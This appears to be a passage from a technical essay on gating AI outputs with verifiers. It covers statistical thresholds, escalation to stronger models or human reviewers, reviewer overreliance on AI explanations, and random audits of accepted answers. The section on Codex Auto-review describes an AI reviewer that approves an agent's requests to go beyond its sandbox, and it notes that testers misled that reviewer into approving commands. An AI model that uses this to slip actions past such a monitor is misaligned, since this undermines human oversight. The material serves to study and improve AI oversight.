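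Fixed-sequence testing can save some labels. It tests the rules in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, allows each one the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. But the strictest rule accepts the fewest answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that, in tests of thresholds on medical questions, one wrong answer among the highest-scoring few can end the sequence before it reaches rules that would have passed. Starting with a rule that accepts enough answers avoids much of this problem. When Balaji did so, with a target set at three quarters of each model's own error rate, average coverage was 16%, compared with 5% under the Bonferroni correction.

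### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes an early system of this kind for language-model judges. The judges predicted which of two responses people would prefer. The models are long out of date, but the design is still a useful template.

To estimate a judge's confidence, the researchers had it imitate five human annotators. They prompted it once per annotator, each time with five example decisions from that annotator, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each response. They used the higher average as the confidence, which was low when the imitated annotators disagreed. On one set of chat responses, this method reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error to 0.095, from 0.217 with its ordinary token probability.

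The threshold was set by fixed-sequence testing on about 500 human judgements. The tests started near a confidence of 1 and moved down until the binomial bound on disagreement exceeded the target.

The full system chained three judges, starting with the cheapest, Mistral-7B. If its confidence was below its threshold, the comparison went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 also fell below its threshold, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 did too, the system gave no verdict. The researchers calibrated each judge only on the comparisons that earlier judges had escalated, and gave each a third of the allowed δ of 10%. If every judge meets the target on the comparisons it decides, the whole system meets it too.

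The table shows the results on real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, over 1,000 random divisions of the data.

| Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all comparisons | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled data | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges with tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

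The method in the second row treats the confidence as if it were calibrated, and almost always misses the target. The method in the third row uses the labels but leaves no margin for chance, so it meets the target about half the time. Jung and colleagues' system met the target in 91% of runs, close to the guaranteed 90%, and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its verdicts.

With five imitated annotators, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per comparison. Using only one annotator made the chain about a third cheaper than GPT-4 and reduced coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

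The guarantee covers agreement with people, who can be wrong. One of the paper's examples asks who "Nicola Tesla" was. One response is "A great electrical engineer". The other is longer, calls Tesla "she" throughout and credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. The annotators unanimously preferred the longer response and Mistral-7B chose it too, so the system counts the verdict as correct. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that this system and a successor, *SCOPE* (2026), cover only preferences between two responses, and applies the same kind of guarantee to factual correctness. A gate for factual answers needs labels from fact-checking, whichever statistical test it uses.

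### PriceCheck's tested rules

Lee and colleagues tested PriceCheck against correct answers, using the MATH-500 data that gave the per-check rates reported earlier. They wrote down 23 rules, such as "accept if the first three re-solves all match" or "accept at two matches, reject at three mismatches, whichever comes first". Each rule had to pass the binomial test at a significance level of 5%/23, or about 0.2%. To pass at their main target of 1.5% wrong, a rule that accepted no wrong answers would need at least 406 accepted answers.

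They repeated the test on 15 divisions of the data. Five held back all the answers from one generator, and ten held back about half of the problems. At least one rule passed in every division, and they applied the passing rule with the highest coverage to the held-back answers. The chosen rules accepted 76.1% of answers on average, and the error rate among accepted answers stayed below 1.5% in all 15 divisions.

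The next table compares coverage with that of the other scorers, counting a division in which nothing passed as zero.

| Scorer | Target 0.75% | Target 1% | Target 1.5% | Target 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceCheck | 57.0% | 72.1% | **76.1%** | 78.9% |
| Prompted judge, 8B | 20.1% | 61.1% | 71.9% | 80.8% |
| Process reward model | 3.9% | 32.1% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 0% | 0% | 10.2% | 38.6% |
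| Math-Shepherd | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 23.8% |

The judge was only four points behind PriceCheck at the main target and slightly ahead at the 2% target. PriceCheck does better at strict targets, where even a few convincing errors near the top of a scorer's ranking stop every cut-off from passing. A small classifier trained on the calibration labels did poorly, with 8.4% coverage at the main target.

PriceCheck could also search for the passing rule that used the least compute while keeping reasonable coverage. On three of the five splits by generator, that was a rule in which a 1.7B model re-solved the problem first and the 8B model handled only the undecided cases. It accepted 77.7% of answers and used less than a third as many tokens, weighted by model size, as the highest-coverage rule. A similar rule reduced actual processor time by only about 30%.

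The 76.1% is probably too high, because the researchers had designed the 23 rules on data that overlapped with the test. To correct for this, they ran a stricter version 20 times, choosing the rules on one third of the problems, testing them on another third and measuring the results on the last third. A rule passed in only 10 runs. Coverage in those runs was again about 76%, but the average across all 20 was 38.2%, counting failures as zero. The process reward model passed in eight runs and averaged 25.7%. A team starting from scratch with about 700 labelled answers for the test can expect roughly these odds of passing at a 1.5% target.

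### Answers that aren't independent

The binomial test assumes that answers are independent, but Lee and colleagues' data averaged 4.7 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By the formula for effective votes, 4.7 such answers carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, so 1,000 of them carry about as much as 370 answers to different problems.

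In the researchers' own results, the rule that accepts at two matches accepted 1,857 answers, 10 of them wrong. If the answers were independent, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be 0.91%. When the researchers counted problems instead of answers, the limit rose to 1.64%, above the 1.5% target. Yet this rule was the one chosen in seven of the 15 divisions. The limit for three unanimous re-solves rose from 0.47% to 1.20%, still below the target. In a further test with only one answer per problem, no rule passed with the Bonferroni correction in any of 300 attempts.

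So the observed error rates are good, but the formal guarantee is weaker than the headline claim. A company's own data can have the same flaw if the test set includes several answers from one conversation, customer or document. When several checked items come from one AI agent's session, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) suggests either keeping one randomly chosen item per session or treating the session as a single item that counts as wrong if the gate let through any error in it.

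### Traffic that changes after the test

A test result applies only to the mix of questions in the test. In the first section's worked example, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 3.4% to 17.4% when the generator got more answers wrong, even though the verifier stayed the same.

Balaji measured this with thresholds that seven small open models had passed on school mathematics. When he applied them to other problem sets, the error exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new set was harder and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The error among accepted answers closely followed the new set's overall error rate.

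Some changes after calibration do no damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on responses from one group of chatbots and tested them on responses from others, and the judges still met each target in more than 90% of runs. But both sets of conversations were of the same kind and probably about equally hard to judge.

Retrying to get a high score also changes the traffic. When Balaji picked the highest-scoring of 32 attempts, the error among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four cases where any rule passed. A developer who plans to allow retries has to include them in the test.

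### Labels that are wrong

Random labelling mistakes mostly make a gate too cautious. Nearly all accepted answers are correct, so reviewers who make random mistakes will mark more correct answers as wrong than wrong answers as correct. If they mislabel 2% of answers, the gate with 34 errors per 1,000 accepted answers will appear to have about 53 and fail the test. *IntroConformal* (2026) flipped up to 15% of the labels for statements about images. The true error stayed below the target, but the share of withheld cases rose from 25% to 77%.

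Reviewers who consistently overlook the same kind of error cause the opposite problem. Suppose 6% of accepted answers are wrong and the reviewers miss 40% of these. They will find about 36 errors in 1,000 accepted answers, so the gate will pass a test for a 5% error target.

Using a model to label the test answers invites this kind of mistake. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for it by adjusting the target with the labelling model's own error rates, which come from a small set of human labels:

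adjusted target = *b* + (*d* − *b*) × target

Here *d* is the share of wrong answers that the model flags, and *b* is the share of correct answers it flags by mistake. If it flags 60% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, a gate with a true error rate exactly at the 5% target will have a measured error rate of only 3.95%, so the test should use 3.95%. Both rates are estimates, so the test should also include some extra margin.

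For a gate, *d* has to be measured on wrong answers that the verifier accepted. A labelling model that tends to make the same mistakes as the verifier will catch a smaller share of these than of wrong answers in general. If it makes all the same mistakes, *d* is zero, the test finds no real errors, and no adjustment can correct the result.

### Thresholds tuned on the test data

Each time someone looks at the test results, moves the threshold slightly and counts again, they are testing another candidate rule, even if nobody records it. If 20 unrelated rules all had a true error rate exactly at the target, the chance that at least one passed an uncorrected test at the 5% level would be up to 64%.

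Lee and colleagues saw the effect at their strictest target, 0.5%. Without the Bonferroni correction, at least one rule passed in each of the 15 divisions of the data, but some of the chosen rules then exceeded the target on the held-back answers. With the correction, a rule passed in only five divisions, and none of the chosen rules exceeded the target.

Changing the verifier's prompt after reading its mistakes in the test set has the same effect as moving the threshold, and so does adding labels after a failed test and repeating the test until it passes. A developer can experiment freely on one set of labelled answers, as long as a second set stays untouched until the rules are final. If every rule fails on the second set, the developer can use those labels in the next round of development, but the next test needs new ones.

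## Where escalated answers go

Escalation helps only if the destination is right more often than the generator was on the same answers. In the first section's worked example, the gate escalates 1,150 of 10,000 answers. The generator got 450 of those right, so the destination has to be right on more than 39% of the 1,150. If it is right on 80%, users receive 8,550 + 920 = 9,470 correct answers, and delivered accuracy rises from 90% to 94.7%. If it is right on only 30%, delivered accuracy falls to about 89%, which is worse than having no gate. Even a perfect destination would raise accuracy only to 97%, because the gate accepted 300 wrong answers.

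The same calculation works for any gate:

gain in delivered accuracy = share escalated × (destination's accuracy − generator's accuracy, both on the escalated answers)

Here that is 11.5% × (80% − 39.1%), or 4.7 percentage points. The break-even point rises if the verifier escalates many correct answers, as some strong verifiers do, and falls when the generator is weak. In the example's second column, only 300 of the 3,100 escalated answers were correct, so a destination that gets more than 10% of them right improves accuracy.

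A destination's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will handle escalated answers, because those are harder than average. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI fact-checker and crowd workers label the same 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the workers' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the AI was right on 60.5% and the workers on 71.3%. Using the workers' labels for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the confidence cut-off on the same data, so the gain is probably slightly overstated, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

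### Five destinations compared

| Destination | Cost | Delay | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | One more generation at a higher price | Seconds to minutes | It repeats the generator's mistake |
| Second kind of judge | One more verdict | Under a second to minutes | It repeats the verifier's mistake, and a rejection still leaves the user without an answer |
| Person | Wages, usually the largest cost | Minutes of work plus time in the queue | The reviewer defers to a persuasive explanation |
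| Regeneration by the same model | One more generation and one more check | About as long as the first attempt | A later attempt is wrong in a way the verifier misses |
| No answer | Nothing to run | None | The user goes without, even when the withheld answer was correct |

If a service withholds doubtful answers, the accuracy of the answers it delivers overstates how well it serves users. If the gate in the worked example withholds all 1,150 doubtful answers, 96.6% of delivered answers are correct, but only 85.5% of users get a correct answer, compared with 90% without a gate. Withholding answers is worthwhile only where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

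### A stronger model, then a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put a price on each of these outcomes. In their system, a small model answers first, a larger model answers again if the first answer looks doubtful, and a person takes over if the system is still too uncertain. The system adjusts its thresholds to minimise:

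risk = P(wrong answer delivered) + λ_c × average computing cost + λ_a × P(handing over to a person)

λ_a is set to 0.1, so ten handovers to a person count as much as one wrong answer. The formula has no term for the person's mistakes, so it treats human review as perfect. It also treats review as always available, with the same penalty each time.

The experiments tested a cascade of two Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared the cascade's accuracy gain per unit of computation with the gain from using the large model for every question. When the large model checked the small model's answers by estimating the probability that each was correct, the cascade's gain was 118% higher on easy science questions and 38% higher on harder ones. When the small model checked its own answers in the same way, the cascade's gain was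 no higher than that from using the large model for every question.

Neither arrangement showed a clear benefit on two sets of medical questions. A cascade saves money by recognising which answers the cheap model got right, and none of the checks could do that reliably on these sets. In a simulated run of 1,000 questions, where questions could also go to a person, the full system had lower total risk than either model alone on three of the four sets, including one of the medical sets.

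The system estimates the probability that the large model's answer is correct, and calls a person only when that estimate is unstable. As written, the rule would deliver an answer with a stable estimate of 40%. A gate should also test whether the probability is high enough.

### A second kind of judge

A gate can send an escalated answer to a second judge instead of requesting a new answer. The second judge is useful if it is right where the first is wrong, which might be more likely if it is a very different kind of model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* using decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed list of permitted answers and write no text. They compared two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity, with three cheap language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged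 the same 5,003 items, such as whether a chatbot's reply met a certain criterion, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human labels.

The decision models were far cheaper and often about as accurate. Jev judged everything in 29 seconds for six cents, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 950 seconds and cost about $20.

But the language models usually repeated the decision models' most confident errors. The researchers compared each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven data sets with the three language models' answers. Of the 252 language-model verdicts on Jev's errors, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the models' errors were unrelated. For the Decider's errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answers 94.8% of the time and the Decider's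 79.8% of the time. Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, because the human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of Jev's.

Shared errors limit how much a cascade can improve on the judge it escalates to. Suppose Jev decides the items it is confident about and sends the rest to Gemini. The cascade gives Gemini's verdict on the items Jev sends, so it can beat Gemini only on items that Jev keeps and gets right but Gemini gets wrong. If the two judges fail on the same items, there are very few such items. Jev's best cascades had at most 14 on any of the seven data sets.

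When thresholds were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 percentage points, and on six of nine data sets the cascade did worse. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that used the cheap judges as fallbacks gained at most 2.7 points, even when those judges reasoned for longer or read all the criteria at once. But on seven of the nine data sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language-model judge for less than half the cost.

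The Decider had a different problem, since it was often already the best judge. On a set of essays by English learners, it matched the human raters' score 47% of the time, while Gemini matched it 30% of the time. Even a gate that escalated exactly the Decider's mistakes to Gemini would have corrected only 9.4% of them.

Rao and Callison-Burch guess that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but the Decider's results on the essays don't fit this explanation. If they are right, sending escalated answers to another model with the same criteria is a bad choice, and sending them to a person who knows the conventions is a better one. Improving the criteria would be cheaper than either.

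AI reviewers can also be too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by language models on whether work complied with a set of rules. It found that an elaborate record of how the work was done didn't make the models miss more errors, but did make some of them confidently reject correct work. If a gate forwards its full log to another model, that model may therefore reject correct answers.

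### When reviewers are busy

Human attention runs out much sooner than computing power. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, a rating took about 2.4 minutes, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, so one label required about 13 minutes of work. Labeling the 280 escalated sentences would take around 60 hours at that pace.

A fixed threshold ignores how many answers are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the cost of delay to the cost of the review itself. Their best rule accepts an answer when its probability of being correct is at least:

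1 − (cost of a review + extra waiting it causes) / cost of a wrong answer

The accept threshold here is the one from the previous section with a term added for waiting cost. If no further answers arrive, adding an answer to a queue of *b* answers adds a waiting cost of *h*(*b* + 1)/μ, where *h* is the cost of keeping one answer waiting for one period and μ is the chance that a reviewer finishes one in that period. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20, a review costs 1, *h* is 0.05 and μ is 0.5.

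| Answers already waiting | Cost of extra waiting | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.945 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 29 | 3.0 | 0.80 |

As the review queue grows, Saketos and colleagues' system sends users unreviewed answers that are less likely to be correct. When the queue is full, it delivers every new answer, regardless of its probability of being correct, because the model has no option to withhold one. In a medical or legal product, giving no answer would be better than lowering the standard without telling anyone. The model also assumes that experts are always right. In simulations with medical questions, taking the queue into account lowered total costs when reviews fell behind, but made no difference when reviewers cleared each question before the next one arrived.

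A company can also rank the waiting answers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, how much harm the error would do, how long the review takes and whether the reviewer can fix the problem. For example, an answer may be very likely wrong because a document is missing, and a reviewer without the document can't do much about it. The evidence for this ranking is thin. On a benchmark with a review budget of 20%, the ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure and beat it on another, but the second result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

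Changing the order in which people review answers does not reliably catch errors that look safe. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined answers to financial questions when people could review only 20% of them. Choosing answers by signals from the model's output caught 7% to 25% of the confident wrong ones. Choosing them with probes of the model's internal activations caught 26% to 40%, so most of these errors still reached users.

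Software teams face the same shortage and often save human reviewers for risky changes. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a Meta system that merges low-risk code changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a language-model review. Anthropic's Claude Code team tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverted changes or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Reverted changes and incidents, like user complaints, reveal only the errors that somebody noticed.

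### What to show a reviewer

Passing the verifier's explanation along with the answer saves the reviewer time, but it has a drawback, which *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured. In the experiment, 162 members of the public checked AI-extracted facts about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI explanation of the answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

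| Shown to the reviewer | Time per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, because most of the answers were correct and the explanation made people accept nearly every answer. The difference would be large for escalated answers, which are mostly wrong. At these rates, reviewers with the AI explanation would accept about 420 of the 700 wrong answers in the worked example, and reviewers with passages would accept about 135.

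The danger is probably somewhat smaller in practice than in the experiment. The researchers had prompted the explaining model to justify the answer, whereas a verifier that escalates an answer has usually flagged a possible problem with it. The participants also had no stake in the data, and professional reviewers may be more careful.

Jain and colleagues ran a closer test of escalation, because the AI that helped their reviewers was the same one whose uncertainty had caused the escalation. They tried nine forms of help on the 280 low-confidence sentences, and only one clearly improved on the unassisted reviewers' average of 69.3%. Reviewers who saw search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, averaged 73.3%. This helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well helped more when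 the AI was right, but reviewers did significantly worse than unassisted ones when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, had almost no effect either way.

In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of reviewers who saw only the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unassisted reviewers had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. A company should therefore repeat such tests as its reviewers gain experience.

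Explanations help more on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They answered 48.5% correctly with only the AI's prediction and 72.5% with its explanation, while the AI alone scored 60%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the argument step by step, whereas an explanation of an article can misreport the article's contents. Even with the LSAT questions, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

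Overreliance on AI includes accepting its wrong outputs. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that explain the AI or its uncertainty. For escalated answers, the experiments mostly favour having reviewers consider the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that few people open links to sources, so the evidence should appear next to the answer. For lists and summaries, reviewers should also have the full document, since Irons and colleagues found signs that short passages leave out too much. If the interface shows the verifier's verdict at all, it should do so only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

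### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every code change in its internal repositories. The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, and it posts a comment when it finds a problem. A comment escalates the change to its author, while the absence of one works much like acceptance.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they tuned the reviewer for precision over recall. Precision here means the share of comments that are right, and recall the share of real problems that get a comment. They reasoned that developers ignore a noisy tool, so a comment should appear only if its expected value is positive:

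P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take up 100 minutes later, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth posting if it is at least 18% likely to be right. If checking takes an hour, the threshold rises to 64%. A check can take that long. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment as wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right.

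The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments. When people wrote the change, authors act on 53% of the comments. These rates suggest that the comments are often useful, but they don't measure how many bugs were in the 64% of Codex changes that drew no comment. Because the reviewer is tuned for precision, it withholds its less certain findings, so the absence of a comment is weaker evidence that the code is correct.

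OpenAI tested recall only on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test could not include bugs that both reviewers tend to miss. When the researchers reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, its recall fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, the arrangement most exposed to shared errors. Trębacz said that people were already starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that need later bug fixes, which is encouraging but indirect evidence.

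### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask the user before going beyond those limits. With Auto-review switched on, a separate agent approves or denies these requests instead, and the sandbox's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the routing with 10,000 actions from internal use:

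| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Most Codex actions need no check, and a model reviews the rest. When the model denies an action, it gives a reason so that Codex can try again, and a person is the last resort. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials. Repeated denials stop the run, which limits Codex's chances of finding a request that the reviewer wrongly approves. About 99% of reviewed actions go ahead. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, and OpenAI says the system reduces interruptions roughly 200-fold overall.

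These figures don't show how many harmful actions Auto-review approved. The table would be the same whether seven of the 720 requests were harmful and it denied all of them (*f* = 0), or 14 were harmful and it denied half (*f* = 50%). OpenAI measured the approval rate on requests that users had also approved, but one of its reasons for building the system was that users approve commands they don't fully understand. Because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic, OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure how many the reviewer catches. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and it doesn't review the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox.

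## Measuring the errors among accepted answers

Rajput and colleagues built a system that let them count the wrong answers a verifier accepts. A small open model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family solved mathematics problems, an OpenAI model acted as the verifier and judged each solution, and a third model, the teacher, replaced the solutions the verifier rejected. The verifier saw the problem and the full solution but not the reference answer, which the researchers used only for measurement.

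With a seven-billion-parameter generator and GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the system's dashboard showed an error rate of about 3% throughout the experiment, but the true error rate among delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. The true rate rose because the researchers were also retraining the generator, but in a copy of the system without retraining, about 13% of delivered answers were still wrong.

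The dashboard showed the share of delivered answers that the same verifier would reject if it checked them again. Because the verifier's settings were fixed and its verdicts stored, it again accepted every answer it had accepted before, including the wrong ones. Only rejections of the teacher's replacement answers could raise the figure.

### What a stronger verifier changed

GPT-4o mini's *f* rose from 12% (95% interval 8% to 17%) for the smallest generator to 55% (44% to 66%) for one with 14 billion parameters. The intervals do not overlap, so the rise is real. The three largest generators, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not clearly differ, which suggests that *f* levels off.

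Rajput and colleagues also kept the seven-billion-parameter generator and changed the verifier, this time on harder competition problems. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. The researchers conclude that a strong verifier cancels the savings expected from the cheap generator.

Most of the escalations resulted from the generator's errors. It answered about 78 of the 200 problems incorrectly, so a perfect verifier would have escalated that many. GPT-4.1 escalated about 92 answers, of which about 74 were wrong. Of the 108 or so answers it accepted, about four were wrong, an error rate of just under 4%.

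The exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The researchers ran each training experiment only once, so another run might not show the same rise from 14% to 32%. Each estimate of *f* is based on roughly 70 to 170 wrong answers, all in mathematics. The generators were small, and the verifiers date from 2024 and 2025. Newer verifiers can still have a high *f*. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 judged other models' answers to 1,000 questions about images, accepting 84.4% of the correct answers and 40.2% of the wrong ones.

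### Retraining on rejected answers

The retraining was meant to make the system cheaper over time. The teacher corrects each rejected answer, and training the generator on these corrections should reduce later escalations. Rajput and colleagues tried this with two generators and three teachers, and the generators got worse with every teacher. After repeated rounds, the error rate approached 100%, because training on the hardest problems in an unfamiliar style broke the generator's output format.

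A better training method might work, but the generator would still learn only from the errors that the verifier catches. If the generator is wrong on 20% of questions and the verifier accepts 40% of those wrong answers (*f* = 40%), then 8% of all answers are wrong and accepted. No correction addresses these errors directly, though training on the caught errors may still fix some of them. In a simulation where retraining improved the generator, the delivered error fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off, while the dashboard showed less than 5%.

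The simulation also tested random strong checks as a source of training data. Checking 40% of all answers and training on the corrections lowered the final error only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checks fell on answers that the verifier could already judge. Random checks are much more useful for measuring the error rate, which requires far fewer checks.

### Verification bias

Normally, only escalated answers get the strong check. In the first section's worked example, that check finds the 700 wrong answers that the gate escalated, but not the 300 among the 8,850 accepted answers. The company's records therefore show no errors that the verifier missed, so *f* appears to be zero when it is really 30%. If users report 30 of the 300, *f* appears to be 30/730, or about 4%.

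Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a scan for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%.

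But the 40 patients represent 400, so the five missed cancers represent about 50. A quarter of the patients with an abnormal scan had no biopsy, so the 50 cancers that the scan found represent about 67. The scan therefore missed about 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%. A verifier's *f* can look too low for the same reason if the strong check, like the biopsy, is used less often on accepted answers than on escalated ones.

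The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals had verification bias.

A related bias arises when the two groups get different definitive tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the reference test, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on whether signs of a blood clot appeared later. A company also uses two different tests if it has experts review escalated answers but counts accepted answers as correct unless somebody complains.

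### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Comparing the verifier with other models looks like a cheap way to find the missing errors. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, explains why it fails for errors that all the models share. Each model's output can be written as the truth, plus an error common to all the models, plus an error of its own:

output of model A − output of model B = A's own error − B's own error

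Subtracting one model's answer from the other's cancels both the correct value and any error the models share. Suppose the correct total in a document is 100, but both models miss an attachment worth 20. Model A also misreads a number by +1 and model B by −2, so they report 81 and 78. The difference is 3, the same as if both had read the attachment. For yes/no answers, two models agree whenever both are wrong, just as they do when both are right.

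Gun tested this on annual reports that American companies file with the financial regulator. Four open models read the same selected passages from 15,600 reports and flagged any debt covenants, which are numerical limits in a debt agreement, such as a maximum leverage ratio. Gun then changed one rule shared by all four models, on whether debt contracts attached to a report count as part of it.

Each model flagged about 20% to 22% of reports when attachments were excluded, and counting them raised that share by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, because the models mostly changed their answers on the same reports. Counting attachments also changed a research finding, reducing the measured rise in the share of reports with a covenant between the early 2000s and the early 2020s from about 13 points to less than eight. The models agreed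 about the trend in both cases.

To find the remaining errors, Gun had two stronger models read 420 of the reports in full. Among the reports where all four original models had found no covenant, an estimated 5.2% did contain one (95% interval: 2.5% to 9.2%). A standard statistical model that infers accuracy from patterns of agreement had estimated the chance of such an error at below one in 10,000.

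All 16 missed covenants in the main sample traced back to rules that the four models shared. Five were outside the passages that keyword rules had selected. Eight were of a kind that the instructions didn't ask for, and two gave the limit as a formula, which the software didn't count as a number. All four models found the last one, but the software rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break.

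The 5.2% figure depends on a broad definition of a covenant and falls to about 1% under a narrower one. The two readers were also language models, so they may both have missed some of the same things. But the cancellation doesn't depend on these figures. A verifier from another company won't detect a missing document if it reads the same search results as the generator. The consistency floor described earlier can expose some shared errors without labels, but only those that make the models contradict themselves. Finding the rest requires checking some accepted answers against the truth.

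### Auditing accepted answers

An audit is a strong check on a randomly chosen answer. Random choice matters because a limited number of checks otherwise shows very little about the unchecked answers. If reviewers check 300 of the 8,850 accepted answers and find ten errors, they know for certain only that between 10 and 8,560 of the accepted answers are wrong. If software chose the 300 at random, the other answers probably have a similar error rate, so the overall rate is likely to be near 3.3%.

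The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every accepted answer a chance of selection, based on facts known at the time, such as the question type or the verifier's score. Some groups can have a higher chance than others, but no answer's chance can be zero.
2. Let software make the random choice, and store each answer's chance of selection with it.
3. Send the chosen answers to the strong check, mixed with escalated ones and without the verifier's verdict, so that reviewers can't tell which answers the gate accepted.
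4. Weight each wrong answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. An error with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten errors.

The estimate is:

error among accepted answers = (1/*A*) × Σ over wrong answers found of 1/π

Here *A* is the number of accepted answers and π is an answer's chance of selection. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The audits can happen after delivery, so they don't delay answers.

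Suppose a second model objects to 1,000 of the 8,850 accepted answers in the worked example, and the company audits these more heavily.

| | Second model objects | No objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 1,000 | 7,850 | 8,850 |
| Audited | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of selection | 10% | 2.5% | |
| Wrong answers found | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Each one counts as | 10 | 39 | |
| **Estimated wrong answers** | **100** | **196** | **296** |

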